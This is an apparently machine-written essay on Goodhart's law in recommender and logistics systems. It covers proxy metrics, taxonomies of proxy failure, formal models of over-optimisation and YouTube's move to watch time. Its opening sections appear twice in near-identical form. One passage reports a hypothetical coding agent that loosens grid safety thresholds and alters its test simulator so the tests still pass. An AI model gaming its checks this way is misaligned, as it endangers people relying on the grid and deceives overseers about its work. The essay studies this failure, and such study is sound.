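# Goodhart's law in recommendation and logistics systems: how proxy metrics stand in for human values, and where they fail

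## What Goodhart's law says and how proxies enter deployed systems

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure becomes a less reliable guide to what people want once they make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the remark about monetary policy in 1975. Other writers have since applied it to school tests, university audits, search engines and machine learning.

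Goodhart's law concerns a goal and a proxy. The goal is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy is a measurable quantity people use in its place, usually because the two have tended to rise and fall together. Much commercial software uses proxies. Recommender systems, which choose and order videos, posts or songs for each user, rely largely on recorded behaviour such as clicks and viewing time. Logistics systems, which decide who carries what, by which route and when, rely on minutes, distances and items handled.

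### From monetary targets to a general rule

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly. They chose to manage it through an intermediate target, the monetary aggregates, which are different measures of the total money in an economy. Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had so far moved most steadily with national income. Britain changed its approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy".

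By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and inflation of those years would have weakened them anyway, according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted online that is evidently Goodhart's own. But the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that governments had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The account describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation, and Goodhart used the word "throwaway" again in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*. This is thin support for what people now cite as a law, so the later cases need their own evidence.

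The same account gives two reasons for the collapse. First, people subject to a target change their behaviour to meet it, which economists know as part of the Lucas critique. Second, the authority that announced the target wants to show success, so it may adjust its own conduct or ignore manipulation it notices. Writers on the law tend to focus on the first reason, but the second applies just as well to a company that reports on its own metrics.

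Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion about social statistics at around the same time, arguably earlier. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his claim that the more a quantitative indicator is used in social decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt" the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell goes beyond Goodhart by predicting damage to the activity as well as to the indicator. In one of his examples, contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains on an achievement test taught the answers to particular test items. When this came out, they replied that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal. The contract did set that goal, but it was not what the schools had wanted.

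The sentence most people quote came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it from Goodhart through a 1996 reformulation by Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the audit of British universities, Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's but also stronger, because he said that regularities *tend* to collapse.

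### A modest claim and a strong one

Strathern's sentence describes what happens to the measure but not what happens to the goal. People who invoke the law often conflate the two.

On the modest reading of Goodhart's law, the proxy only becomes less informative. Suppose a teacher coaches a class in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may then correlate less than before, because the pupils now differ less in one of the things that linked the scores. Manheim and Garrabrant, who use this example, point out that the pupils are not necessarily worse off. On the strong reading, pursuing the proxy leads to worse results on the goal itself.

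*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) formalises a related distinction between a weak law, where over-optimising a metric is useless for the goal, and a strong law, where it is harmful. The paper proves that which law applies depends on how often the metric and the goal disagree by very large amounts.

The claims also need different evidence. A drop in correlation is enough to establish the modest claim. The strong claim requires a measure of the goal that doesn't come from the proxy, and many deployed systems lack one because they adopted a proxy when the goal proved hard to measure. For example, a platform can't tell from viewing figures alone that its users have come to regret their viewing.

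### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who wants a high value of the goal, G, but can see only a metric, M. The regulator accepts any state of the world in which M reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold is one way to apply more optimisation pressure, meaning a harder search for whatever raises M. They distinguish four mechanisms by which M and G can diverge: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

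Regressional failure requires only noise. If M equals G plus random error, the cases with the highest M will tend to have both a high G and a positive error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Tall people play better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one, and a team that looks only at height will overrate its recruits. Picking on height is still better than picking at random. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest form to overcome, because anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can mark the scores down accordingly. Manheim and Garrabrant say it cannot be avoided. I think both can be right, because marking down the scores corrects the forecast but doesn't add the missing information about speed or skill.

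## What Goodhart's law says and how proxies enter deployed systems

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure becomes a less reliable guide to what people want once they make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the remark in 1975 about monetary policy. Other writers have since applied it to school tests, university audits, search engines and machine learning.

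Goodhart's law concerns a goal, which is what the people involved want, whether or not anyone can measure it, and a proxy, which is a measurable quantity used in its place, usually because the two have tended to rise and fall together. Much commercial software uses proxies. Recommender systems, which choose and order videos, posts or songs for each user, rely largely on recorded behaviour such as clicks and viewing time. Logistics systems, which decide who carries what, by which route and when, rely on minutes, distances and the number of items handled.

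### From monetary targets to a general rule

Central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly. They chose the monetary aggregates, different ways of totalling the money in an economy, as an intermediate target they could manage. Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had so far moved most steadily with national income. Britain changed its approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy".

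By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted online and evidently Goodhart's own, grants that the oil shock and inflation of those years might have weakened them anyway. But the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that governments had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The account describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and Goodhart used the word "throwaway" again in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*. People now cite the line as a law, but the support for it was thin, so later cases need their own evidence.

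The same account gives two reasons for such collapses. First, people subject to a target change their behaviour to meet it, a point central to what economists call the Lucas critique. Second, the authority that set the target wants to show success once it has announced a number, so it may adjust its own conduct or ignore manipulation it notices. The same applies to a company that reports on its own metrics.

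Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion about social statistics at around the same time, and arguably earlier. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his version, which says that the more a quantitative indicator is used in social decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt" the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell goes further than Goodhart by predicting damage to the activity as well as to the measure. In one of his examples, contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains on an achievement test taught the answers to particular test items. When this came out, they replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. That may have been a fair reading of the contract, but it was not what the schools had wanted.

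The wording most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), who was writing about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'*. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it from Goodhart to Strathern through a 1996 reformulation by Keith Hoskin. Strathern's version is easier to remember than Goodhart's and makes a stronger claim, since he said only that regularities *tend* to collapse.

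### A modest claim and a strong one

Strathern's sentence is about the measure and leaves open what happens to the goal. It is easy to confuse a claim about one with a claim about the other.

On the modest reading of Goodhart's law, the proxy just becomes less informative. If a teacher coaches a class in general test-taking skills, for example, scores on two tests may become less correlated, because the coaching has changed one of the things that linked them. Manheim and Garrabrant, who use this example, point out that the overall outcome isn't necessarily worse than before. On the strong reading, pursuing the proxy leads to worse results on the goal itself.

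El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, formally distinguish a weak version of the law, in which over-optimising a metric is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that which version applies depends on how likely very large gaps between the metric and the goal are.

The claims also need different evidence. A drop in correlation can support the modest claim, but establishing the strong one requires a measure of the goal that doesn't come from the proxy. Such a measure is often missing, because a common reason for using a proxy is that the goal is hard to measure. For example, a platform's viewing figures can't show by themselves that users have come to regret their viewing.

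### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who wants a high value of the goal, G, but can act only on a proxy metric, M. The regulator accepts any state of the world in which M reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold is one way to apply more optimisation pressure, which means searching harder for whatever raises M. They then distinguish four mechanisms by which M and G can diverge.

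Noise alone is enough to cause the regressional form. If M equals G plus random error, the cases with the highest M will tend to have both a high G and a positive error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Tall people do better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. A team that looks only at height will overrate its recruits, though it will still do better than a team that picks at random. *Embedded Agency* treats this as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can mark the scores down accordingly. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. The two positions are compatible because marking down the scores corrects the forecast but does not supply the information about speed or skill that height leaves out.

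In the extremal form, selecting for extreme values of a proxy leads to conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may work well on ordinary days but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Anyone who uses its readings to estimate storm damage will then be wrong about the most destructive storms. Sometimes the model was always too simple, but the error was too small to notice in the range people had observed. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change can be sharp and earlier data give little warning of it.

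A teacher who alters the grades in the register produces the causal form of Goodhart's law. Grades were a sign of learning, but altering them doesn't change what the students learned. This form doesn't require noise, extreme values or bad intent. Manheim and Garrabrant's other example is a planner who uses a map of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, and builds so many in one place that they slow the wind.

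The adversarial form requires a second party with aims of its own. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes, 2024) describes how early search engines such as AltaVista ranked pages largely by how well their words matched the query. Website owners responded by stuffing their pages with popular keywords, some of them in hidden text, which made the match a worse measure of whether a page was useful to the person searching. A better-known example is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. The story may not be true, but it illustrates the strong claim because there were more snakes at the end than at the start.

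These forms overlap in practice. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional form does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection looks historically correct, because Goodhart was describing a relationship that broke under pressure, whereas noise was there from the beginning. Manheim and Garrabrant also say that their categories do not match the original discussion. The scheme is still useful for diagnosis, because a remedy for noise will not do much about cheating.

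### The score behind a feed

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) describes, in simplified form, a design that many commercial recommenders share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast filter then cuts what may be billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate, and the system shows the user the highest-scoring ones, often after another step to add variety.

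The ranking score is where the proxy does most of its work. In its basic form it is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × predicted probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × predicted probability of a reply) + …

with one term for each action that the designers have chosen to count. Many systems add signals of other kinds, such as the credibility of the source. The probabilities come from models that engineers train on past behaviour, while the weights are choices about what matters. An invented example shows how much can hang on them. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, and post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 1.5% chance of a reply. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 2, A wins by 0.11 to 0.07. If a reply counts 20, B wins by 0.34 to 0.20. The user and the predictions are the same in both cases. Nor does the formula distinguish a grateful reply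 from a furious one, unless somebody adds a term for it.

Stray and colleagues use "engagement" for the user behaviours that go into such a score. These are things people do in normal use of a platform that designers believe correlate with value to someone. That someone may be the user, the platform or another party, so a system can increase engagement and still do little for the user. Designers rely on engagement partly because it is many orders of magnitude more plentiful than survey answers. To make up for the shortage of answers, some platforms train a model to predict how each user *would* answer a survey question. The prediction is also a proxy, and Stray and colleagues say that operators must keep checking it against real answers.

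### The objective behind a delivery round

A logistics system usually starts from an optimisation problem. In a textbook version, the planner has a set of parcels, a set of vans and a cost for every leg between two stops. The software looks for the plan that makes the following total as small as possible:

total cost = sum, over every leg that a van drives, of the cost of that leg

This is the objective function, the formula that the system tries to minimise or maximise. The quantity may be money, distance or time. Without other rules, the software would minimise it by delivering nothing, so the planner adds constraints, which are limits that a plan must respect however much breaking them would save. Every parcel must reach its address, no van may carry more than it holds, and no driver may work past the permitted hours. A warehouse version might minimise walking time between shelves while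 requiring every order to be ready before the lorry leaves.

Proxies are less obvious in logistics systems than in a feed. Anything missing from both the objective and the constraints has no effect on which plan the system chooses. If neither accounts for driver fatigue, a plan that exhausts the driver to save one minute ranks above a plan that does not. A constraint protects what people value only up to its limit. Under a ten-hour cap on shifts, a plan of nine hours and fifty-five minutes is as acceptable as one of eight hours, so the system chooses whichever is cheaper.

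The inputs can be proxies as well. The planner may use times from earlier rounds to estimate how long a stop takes. If drivers ran between doors to finish on time, the recorded stops will be short, and the planner may treat those times as normal in the next plan.

### Software that optimises and people under a score

In the examples so far, either a program or a person acts to raise the proxy. A ranking model that promotes posts likely to draw replies selects the posts with high scores. The users are not trying to raise those scores and may not know they exist. A warehouse worker whose manager receives an hourly pick rate, by contrast, knows about the number, cares about the consequences and can change how they work. Researchers use the term "algorithmic management" for the use of software to assign, time, score or discipline work in this way.

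Manheim and Garrabrant model the effect of an incentive with an equation in which the agent's new goal equals the old goal plus the regulator's metric. A warehouse picker's old goal might be to earn a wage and go home uninjured. Adding the pick rate to that goal gives the picker a reason to lift faster and skip the step stool. Calling this "gaming" would be unfair, since the employer created the motive and the worker may get hurt.

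Both problems often occur in a single system. On a video platform, the software optimises predicted viewing, and the people who make the videos study what it promotes and adapt to it. The remedies differ because better data can fix an error in a prediction model, but people adapt to the improved measure as well. One defence is to keep the formula secret, but Deepak P and colleagues doubt that secrecy can hold against many intelligent adversaries. They point instead to proposals for a proxy that is simple and hard for outsiders to manipulate.

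### Rich values and construct validity

Some goals are easy to state even if they are hard to reach, such as delivering a parcel to the right house. Others are rich values, which are goods with several parts whose content depends on context and judgement. A worthwhile evening on a feed might include a laugh, news of a friend, something learned and a sensible bedtime, in proportions that vary between people and from day to day. Decent warehouse work includes freedom from back injury, a pace that a person can keep up for years, and a supervisor who listens when someone reports a loose shelf. Extra speed does not obviously make up for the lack of any of these.

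A system's designers must choose a measurement to represent such a value before the system can use it. Construct validity is the degree to which that measurement captures the intended concept. Stray and colleagues list several tests of it from the social sciences. One is whether the measure covers all the relevant parts of the concept. Minutes on a feed leave out regret and lost sleep, and items picked per hour leave out injuries. Another is whether it agrees with other accepted measures, such as what users report in a survey. A third is whether it picks up something else by mistake. If older people read more slowly, the time they spend on an article will overstate how satisfied they are, and a picker sent to distant shelves will look slow however hard they work.

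Validity is different from reliability, which is whether repeated measurements agree. A scanner can count picks almost perfectly, but the count may still be a poor measure of good work. Validity can also change after someone has checked it. Stray and colleagues note that test scores need a different interpretation once schools use them to decide whether a pupil moves up, because teachers start to teach to the test. Similarly, a manager might find that last year's fastest pickers were also the most careful, but nobody could lose a job over speed that year. The pattern may no longer hold within a month of introducing a quota.

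## Why strong optimisation separates a proxy from its goal

A proxy can diverge from its goal through noise, extreme values, mistaken beliefs about causes or cheating, but knowing the cause isn't enough to judge how much people stand to lose. Economists and computer scientists have built small mathematical models to work out when hard optimisation merely wastes effort and when it leaves people worse off. The results depend heavily on assumptions, such as how large the errors can get and whether someone can improve the proxy by sacrificing things it omits.

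### Noise by itself

Suppose a platform wants to find the best of 1,000 new videos. It sees only each video's score, which is its true value to viewers plus an error. Value and error are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

If the platform could see true value, its pick would be worth about 3.24 on average. Instead it picks the video with the highest score. The added error spreads the scores out by a factor of √2, so the top score is about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Half of the variation in scores comes from value and half from error, so on average half of the winning score is true value, and the pick is worth about 2.3.

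So because of noise, the platform gets almost 30% less value than it could have had. Its pick is still better than a random one, as with the basketball team picked on height, and keeps improving as the platform searches more videos. With a million videos to choose from, the top score would be about 6.9 and the true value of the pick about 3.4.

The correlation between score and value is weaker among the top scorers, at only about 0.25 within the top thousandth compared with 0.71 across all the videos. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with normal errors this correlation falls towards zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly. A manager who looked only at the top scorers might decide that the score had stopped working, but the highest scorer would still have the highest expected value, so only the modest version of Goodhart's law applies here.

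### Errors that are occasionally enormous

If errors follow a bell curve, an error more than five standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 3.5 million draws. Very large errors may be more common in web traffic, where a video can get a huge number of views because a celebrity mocked it.

In an invented example, video quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a platform picks the video with the highest score. For 99 videos in 100, the score equals the quality. The remaining video also gets a burst of stray traffic that adds 10 to 1,000 points to its score and is unrelated to quality. If the platform picks from ten videos, usually none has had a burst, and the winner's quality is about 0.9. If it picks from 1,000, about ten have had bursts, and the video with the biggest burst wins. That winner's average quality is 0.5, the same as a video chosen at random.

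Statisticians call an error heavy-tailed when huge values are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. One standard example is a power law, where the chance of exceeding some size falls only as a power of that size. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, measured by a proxy with power-law error. As selection on the proxy tightens, the expected value of the goal rises, then drops sharply and ends up where it would have been with no selection.

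The drop occurs because, when errors follow a power law, an error that exceeds a high level tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. A low-value item needs a larger error to reach the threshold, so when it does, it tends to overshoot by more. Among the items past the threshold, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores, and the correlation between score and value turns negative.

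Whether a heavy-tailed error makes strong selection harmful also depends on the goal's tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the proxy tracks the goal very well at extreme values. In one case they plot where the error has the heavier tail, selection becomes harmful only at about one in four million. If the goal is bounded, the harm can begin under much weaker selection. Their rough rule for heavy-tailed errors is that a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal justifies selecting no more strictly than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A recommender that shows a dozen items out of millions selects far more strictly than that, but whether its errors are heavy-tailed would have to be measured.

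These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Without that assumption, the harm can be arbitrarily large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has its heaviest tail where the goal's value is lowest. Strict selection on the proxy then favours the worst outcomes. A platform whose most harmful posts also had the most erratic traffic might be in this position.

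They also simulate a recommender that changes its user's taste. Each item of content is a number, and the user's original taste is 0.2. After each item, the user says whether the next number should be higher or lower, based on their current taste, which blends the original one with everything they have seen so far. The recommender then moves in that direction by a step that shrinks over time. The designer chooses the initial step size by testing candidates on a model of the user that underestimates how fast exposure shifts taste.

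Across 100,000 candidate step sizes, predicted and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. But the step size with the best predicted score had an actual score of 986, less than 2% of the best actual score of 56,539.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang say this simulation is not compelling evidence that the law applies in practice, and part of the dramatic result comes from the scoring rule. An exact match earns 100,000 points in a round and a miss of 0.1 earns about 100, so the total for a hundred rounds depends on a few near-perfect hits. The rule also measures closeness to the user's current taste, not the original one. The simulation therefore shows how far a recommender's score can fall when it misjudges how users change, but it provides little evidence about whether the change is bad for them. It does support the narrower point that testing a recommender on historical data can't show how it will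 change its own users.

### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can be free of error and still do harm if it counts only part of the goal. Suppose a feed has ten units of a user's attention to divide. It can spend them on a, entertaining clips that people click, or on b, news of friends that people value but rarely click. The user's utility, meaning how well off they are by their own lights, is

U = ln a + ln b, with a + b = 10

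The logarithms mean that each extra unit of either good adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only a.

The feed starts with a = 2 and b = 8, where U is 2.77. Moving attention towards clips helps at first, and U reaches 3.22 when the split is even. After that, the user loses more from each unit of news removed than they gain from the clips that replace it. U is back to 2.77 at a = 8 and falls to about 0 at a = 9.9, although the proxy rises at every step. Anyone who checked the relationship between a = 2 and a = 5 would have correctly found that more clips made users happier in that range.

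*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, a person always wants more of each of several attributes, but limited resources force trade-offs. A machine receives a proxy that omits at least one attribute, and it improves that proxy for as long as it can. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. This is because, while any omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts.

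Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum need not be a disaster if that minimum is comfortable. Their main theorem therefore has two conditions. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of feasible states above any given level of utility must be compact). Diminishing returns like those in the feed example are typically enough for this. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimisation leaves the person at or below that level if the attribute's minimum is low enough, whichever algorithm is used.

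Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers include only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. As the recommender optimises the proxy, total utility rises for a while, flattens and then falls quickly. This happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes. The numbers are illustrative, so the shape of the curve matters more than its timing.

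Leaving something out of the proxy is much worse than weighting it somewhat wrongly. If the feed's proxy were 2 ln a + ln b, which gives clips twice their proper weight, the feed would settle at a = 6.7 and U would be 3.10, close to the best possible 3.22. A weight ten times too large would lower U to 2.11, below the starting point but far from the collapse that occurs when b is missing.

The theorem also assumes that the machine keeps optimising indefinitely and that nobody reacts to the effects. In practice users leave, staff complain and companies change their metrics, often long before an omitted attribute reaches its minimum. The result is therefore a better guide to the direction in which a feed will change than to how far it will go.

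### When people divide the effort themselves

Software divided the attention in the feed example, but in a workplace the person being measured decides where their effort goes. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the tested skills and give up on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Earlier economic models gave the worker a single task, so they couldn't represent the critics' concern.

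In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only one. Pay is a fixed sum plus a rate for measured output. They also depart from most earlier models by assuming that people will do some work without a bonus and don't much mind how they divide it between the tasks.

A client hires a builder to renovate a house. The client can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and a job done without any care is worthless to the client. Under a fixed fee, the builder works the hours they are content to work and splits them between speed and care as the client asks. If the client adds a small bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, so the builder puts all their effort into speed and the job becomes worthless. The best bonus is therefore zero. This is true even if the builder is indifferent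 to risk, so the purpose of the fixed fee is not to protect them from bad luck.

The result is this stark because the builder can swap effort freely between the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also have a more general formula. When the measurement is exact, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the same for unmeasured work. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs of effort, is the amount of unmeasured work they drop for each extra unit of measured work. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and the worker drops half a unit, the bonus rate should be 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6. If doing more of one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the employer should pay more than 10. So whether a bonus does damage depends on how the tasks compete for the worker's time, which differs from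 job to job.

Some facts about real contracts fit the theory. In the American fast-food chains that Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while the managers of company-owned branches typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee has a reason to protect the long-term value of the business because they own it, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. But facts that fit a theory support it less than a test would, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that home renovation contracts, another of their examples, may lack deadline bonuses only because clients keep changing the design.

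Measuring the measured task more accurately would not help the builder's client, because the problem is the work that nobody can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest weaker bonuses, rules that limit competing activities, and a different division of jobs, in which one worker takes the tasks that are easy to measure and another takes the rest. A warehouse could separate picking from hazard inspection in this way, but each picker would still have to protect their own back from injury.

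### When people choose what they do not want

Platforms often treat what users do as evidence of what they want. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

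Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. It works as follows.

- The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it.
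- Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability p, and the user then moves on to the next item without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.
- The reflective self can leave only when the impulsive self isn't hooked. It knows this about itself, and it visits the platform only if it expects to gain overall.

A session therefore has a worthwhile part, with an average length of 1/(1 − q) items, and an unwanted part, with an average length of p/(1 − p). Adding up gives

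session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness has a plus sign in the first formula and a minus sign in the second. If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. The table uses the invented values v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
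| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Session length peaks exactly where the net benefit falls to zero, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this doesn't depend on the particular numbers chosen. The platform would see engagement climb steadily until the user suddenly quit. It could also have reached ten items with content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer. If p stays at 0 and q is 0.9, the session again lasts ten items, but the net benefit is 10. Session length alone can't distinguish the two cases.

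Moreish content may also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.8 × p in the same example, the user's benefit grows from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5. Engagement is a good guide up to that point, but it keeps rising to about 13.6 items, where the user again gets nothing.

The platform in this model already aims to make its users happy and has no profit motive, so better intentions would not fix the problem. It lacks information about the content or the user from any source other than engagement.

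Two of the assumptions are questionable. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, and someone who thinks an idle hour of fun needs no defence may disagree. They also assume that users correctly foresee how a visit will go. Such users can't do worse on average than if they stayed away, so the model excludes a person who returns every night and regrets it every time. Habit or poor foresight could make the real losses larger than those in the model.

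### What keeps a proxy useful

Thin-tailed, independent errors are the least harmful case, because stronger selection on the proxy then keeps improving the goal. But designers rarely know how heavy the tail is, because extreme errors are scarce in ordinary data and start to matter only when a system selects for extreme scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between a recommender and its users can produce heavy tails, although they describe part of this argument as speculative.

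Optimising a proxy only weakly is a more general protection. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the earlier theory to much more capable systems. It compares a baseline policy that uses no knowledge of its surroundings with an agent that knows its surroundings thoroughly and maximises a fixed proxy for good outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, the agent does worse than the baseline unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

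Their example is an imagined coding agent that runs an energy grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, and a less capable agent could not have done either.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that what people value is unrelated to what the agent can bring about and, in the basic version, that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Preferences about deliveries violate the second assumption, since a customer who dislikes a parcel arriving two days late will also dislike one arriving three days late. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting similar outcomes share a value, and argue, for a simplified case only, that the problem would remain.

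The same paper has a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. With even a little information about the goal, there is some proxy and some level of pressure that together beat the baseline, provided that some of the equally good baseline policies would turn out better than others. A penalty for straying from the agent's baseline behaviour limits the pressure. The theorem establishes that a good level exists but gives no method for finding it. In the feed example, the right place to stop was a = 5, but the number of clips can't be used to find that point because the proxy rises just as smoothly before it as after it. Somebody therefore has to measure the goal in another way, at least occasionally.

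Constraints can have some of the same effect. A rule that b must never fall below 2 would have stopped the feed at a = 8, where the user is no worse off than at the start, but someone has to notice that b matters before they can write that rule. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a machine holds every omitted attribute fixed, gains on a suitably chosen proxy are gains in utility. They admit that this is hard when the attributes are numerous and unknown.

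They also consider designers who revise the proxy as conditions change. In the feed example, the designers would reward clips until the split is even and then reward news. This approach guarantees improvement if each new proxy covers whatever people currently care about most at the margin, the machine wastes no resources, and it moves slowly enough for the revisions to keep up. If the machine can waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

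A platform can sometimes do much better on the goal while observing only the proxy. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows a user two items at each visit, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items are mildly good for everyone. Niche items delight a few users and are a poor choice for the rest. Engagement records only whether the user took something, so it counts the same whether the user was delighted or indifferent. If niche fans are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by always showing everybody two popular items, so it never learns who the fans are.

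Besbes and colleagues propose an alternative called PEAR, which begins by showing one popular item and one niche item. After every choice, it updates the probability that the user is a fan, and it switches to two popular items when that probability drops below its starting value. If the platform values each visit 99% as much as the one before, PEAR reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4% compared with the popular-only policy. If only the present visit counts, engagement falls by 10.6% and utility rises by 29.3%. Engagement falls less when the platform values future visits because the trial of the niche item is so short. With these numbers, an ordinary user passes over the niche item about 91% of the time, and doing so once ends the trial.

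To use PEAR, a platform must know in advance how common fans are and how much they gain. Besbes and colleagues also test a simpler rule that doesn't require this information. It shows a mixture of types for a fixed number of visits, then sticks with the type the user chose more often. In simulations, this rule gave a similar pattern for only some of the distributions they tried.

The 53% is also an average over very unequal gains. Besbes and colleagues keep the average value of a niche item at zero, so the rarer its fans are, the more it must be worth to each of them. If 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each fan, while a popular item is worth 1 to every user. Their formulas imply that in the limit of very rare fans, the fans get the whole improvement and everyone else does slightly worse than before.

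## Watch time at YouTube and TikTok

In its early years YouTube based its recommendations largely on clicks, a proxy about as coarse as the one Besbes and colleagues model. Viewers see only the title and thumbnail before they click, so uploaders could collect views with a thumbnail that had little to do with the video, a practice known as clickbait. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, gave the example of a tennis fan who clicks on what look like Wimbledon highlights and finds somebody in a bedroom talking about the match.

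In 2012 YouTube began to rank videos by watch time, the number of minutes people spend on them. Unlike clicks, watch time stays low when a video tricks people into opening it, because they usually leave within seconds. Goodrow reports that views immediately dropped by 20% and that the company kept the change anyway.

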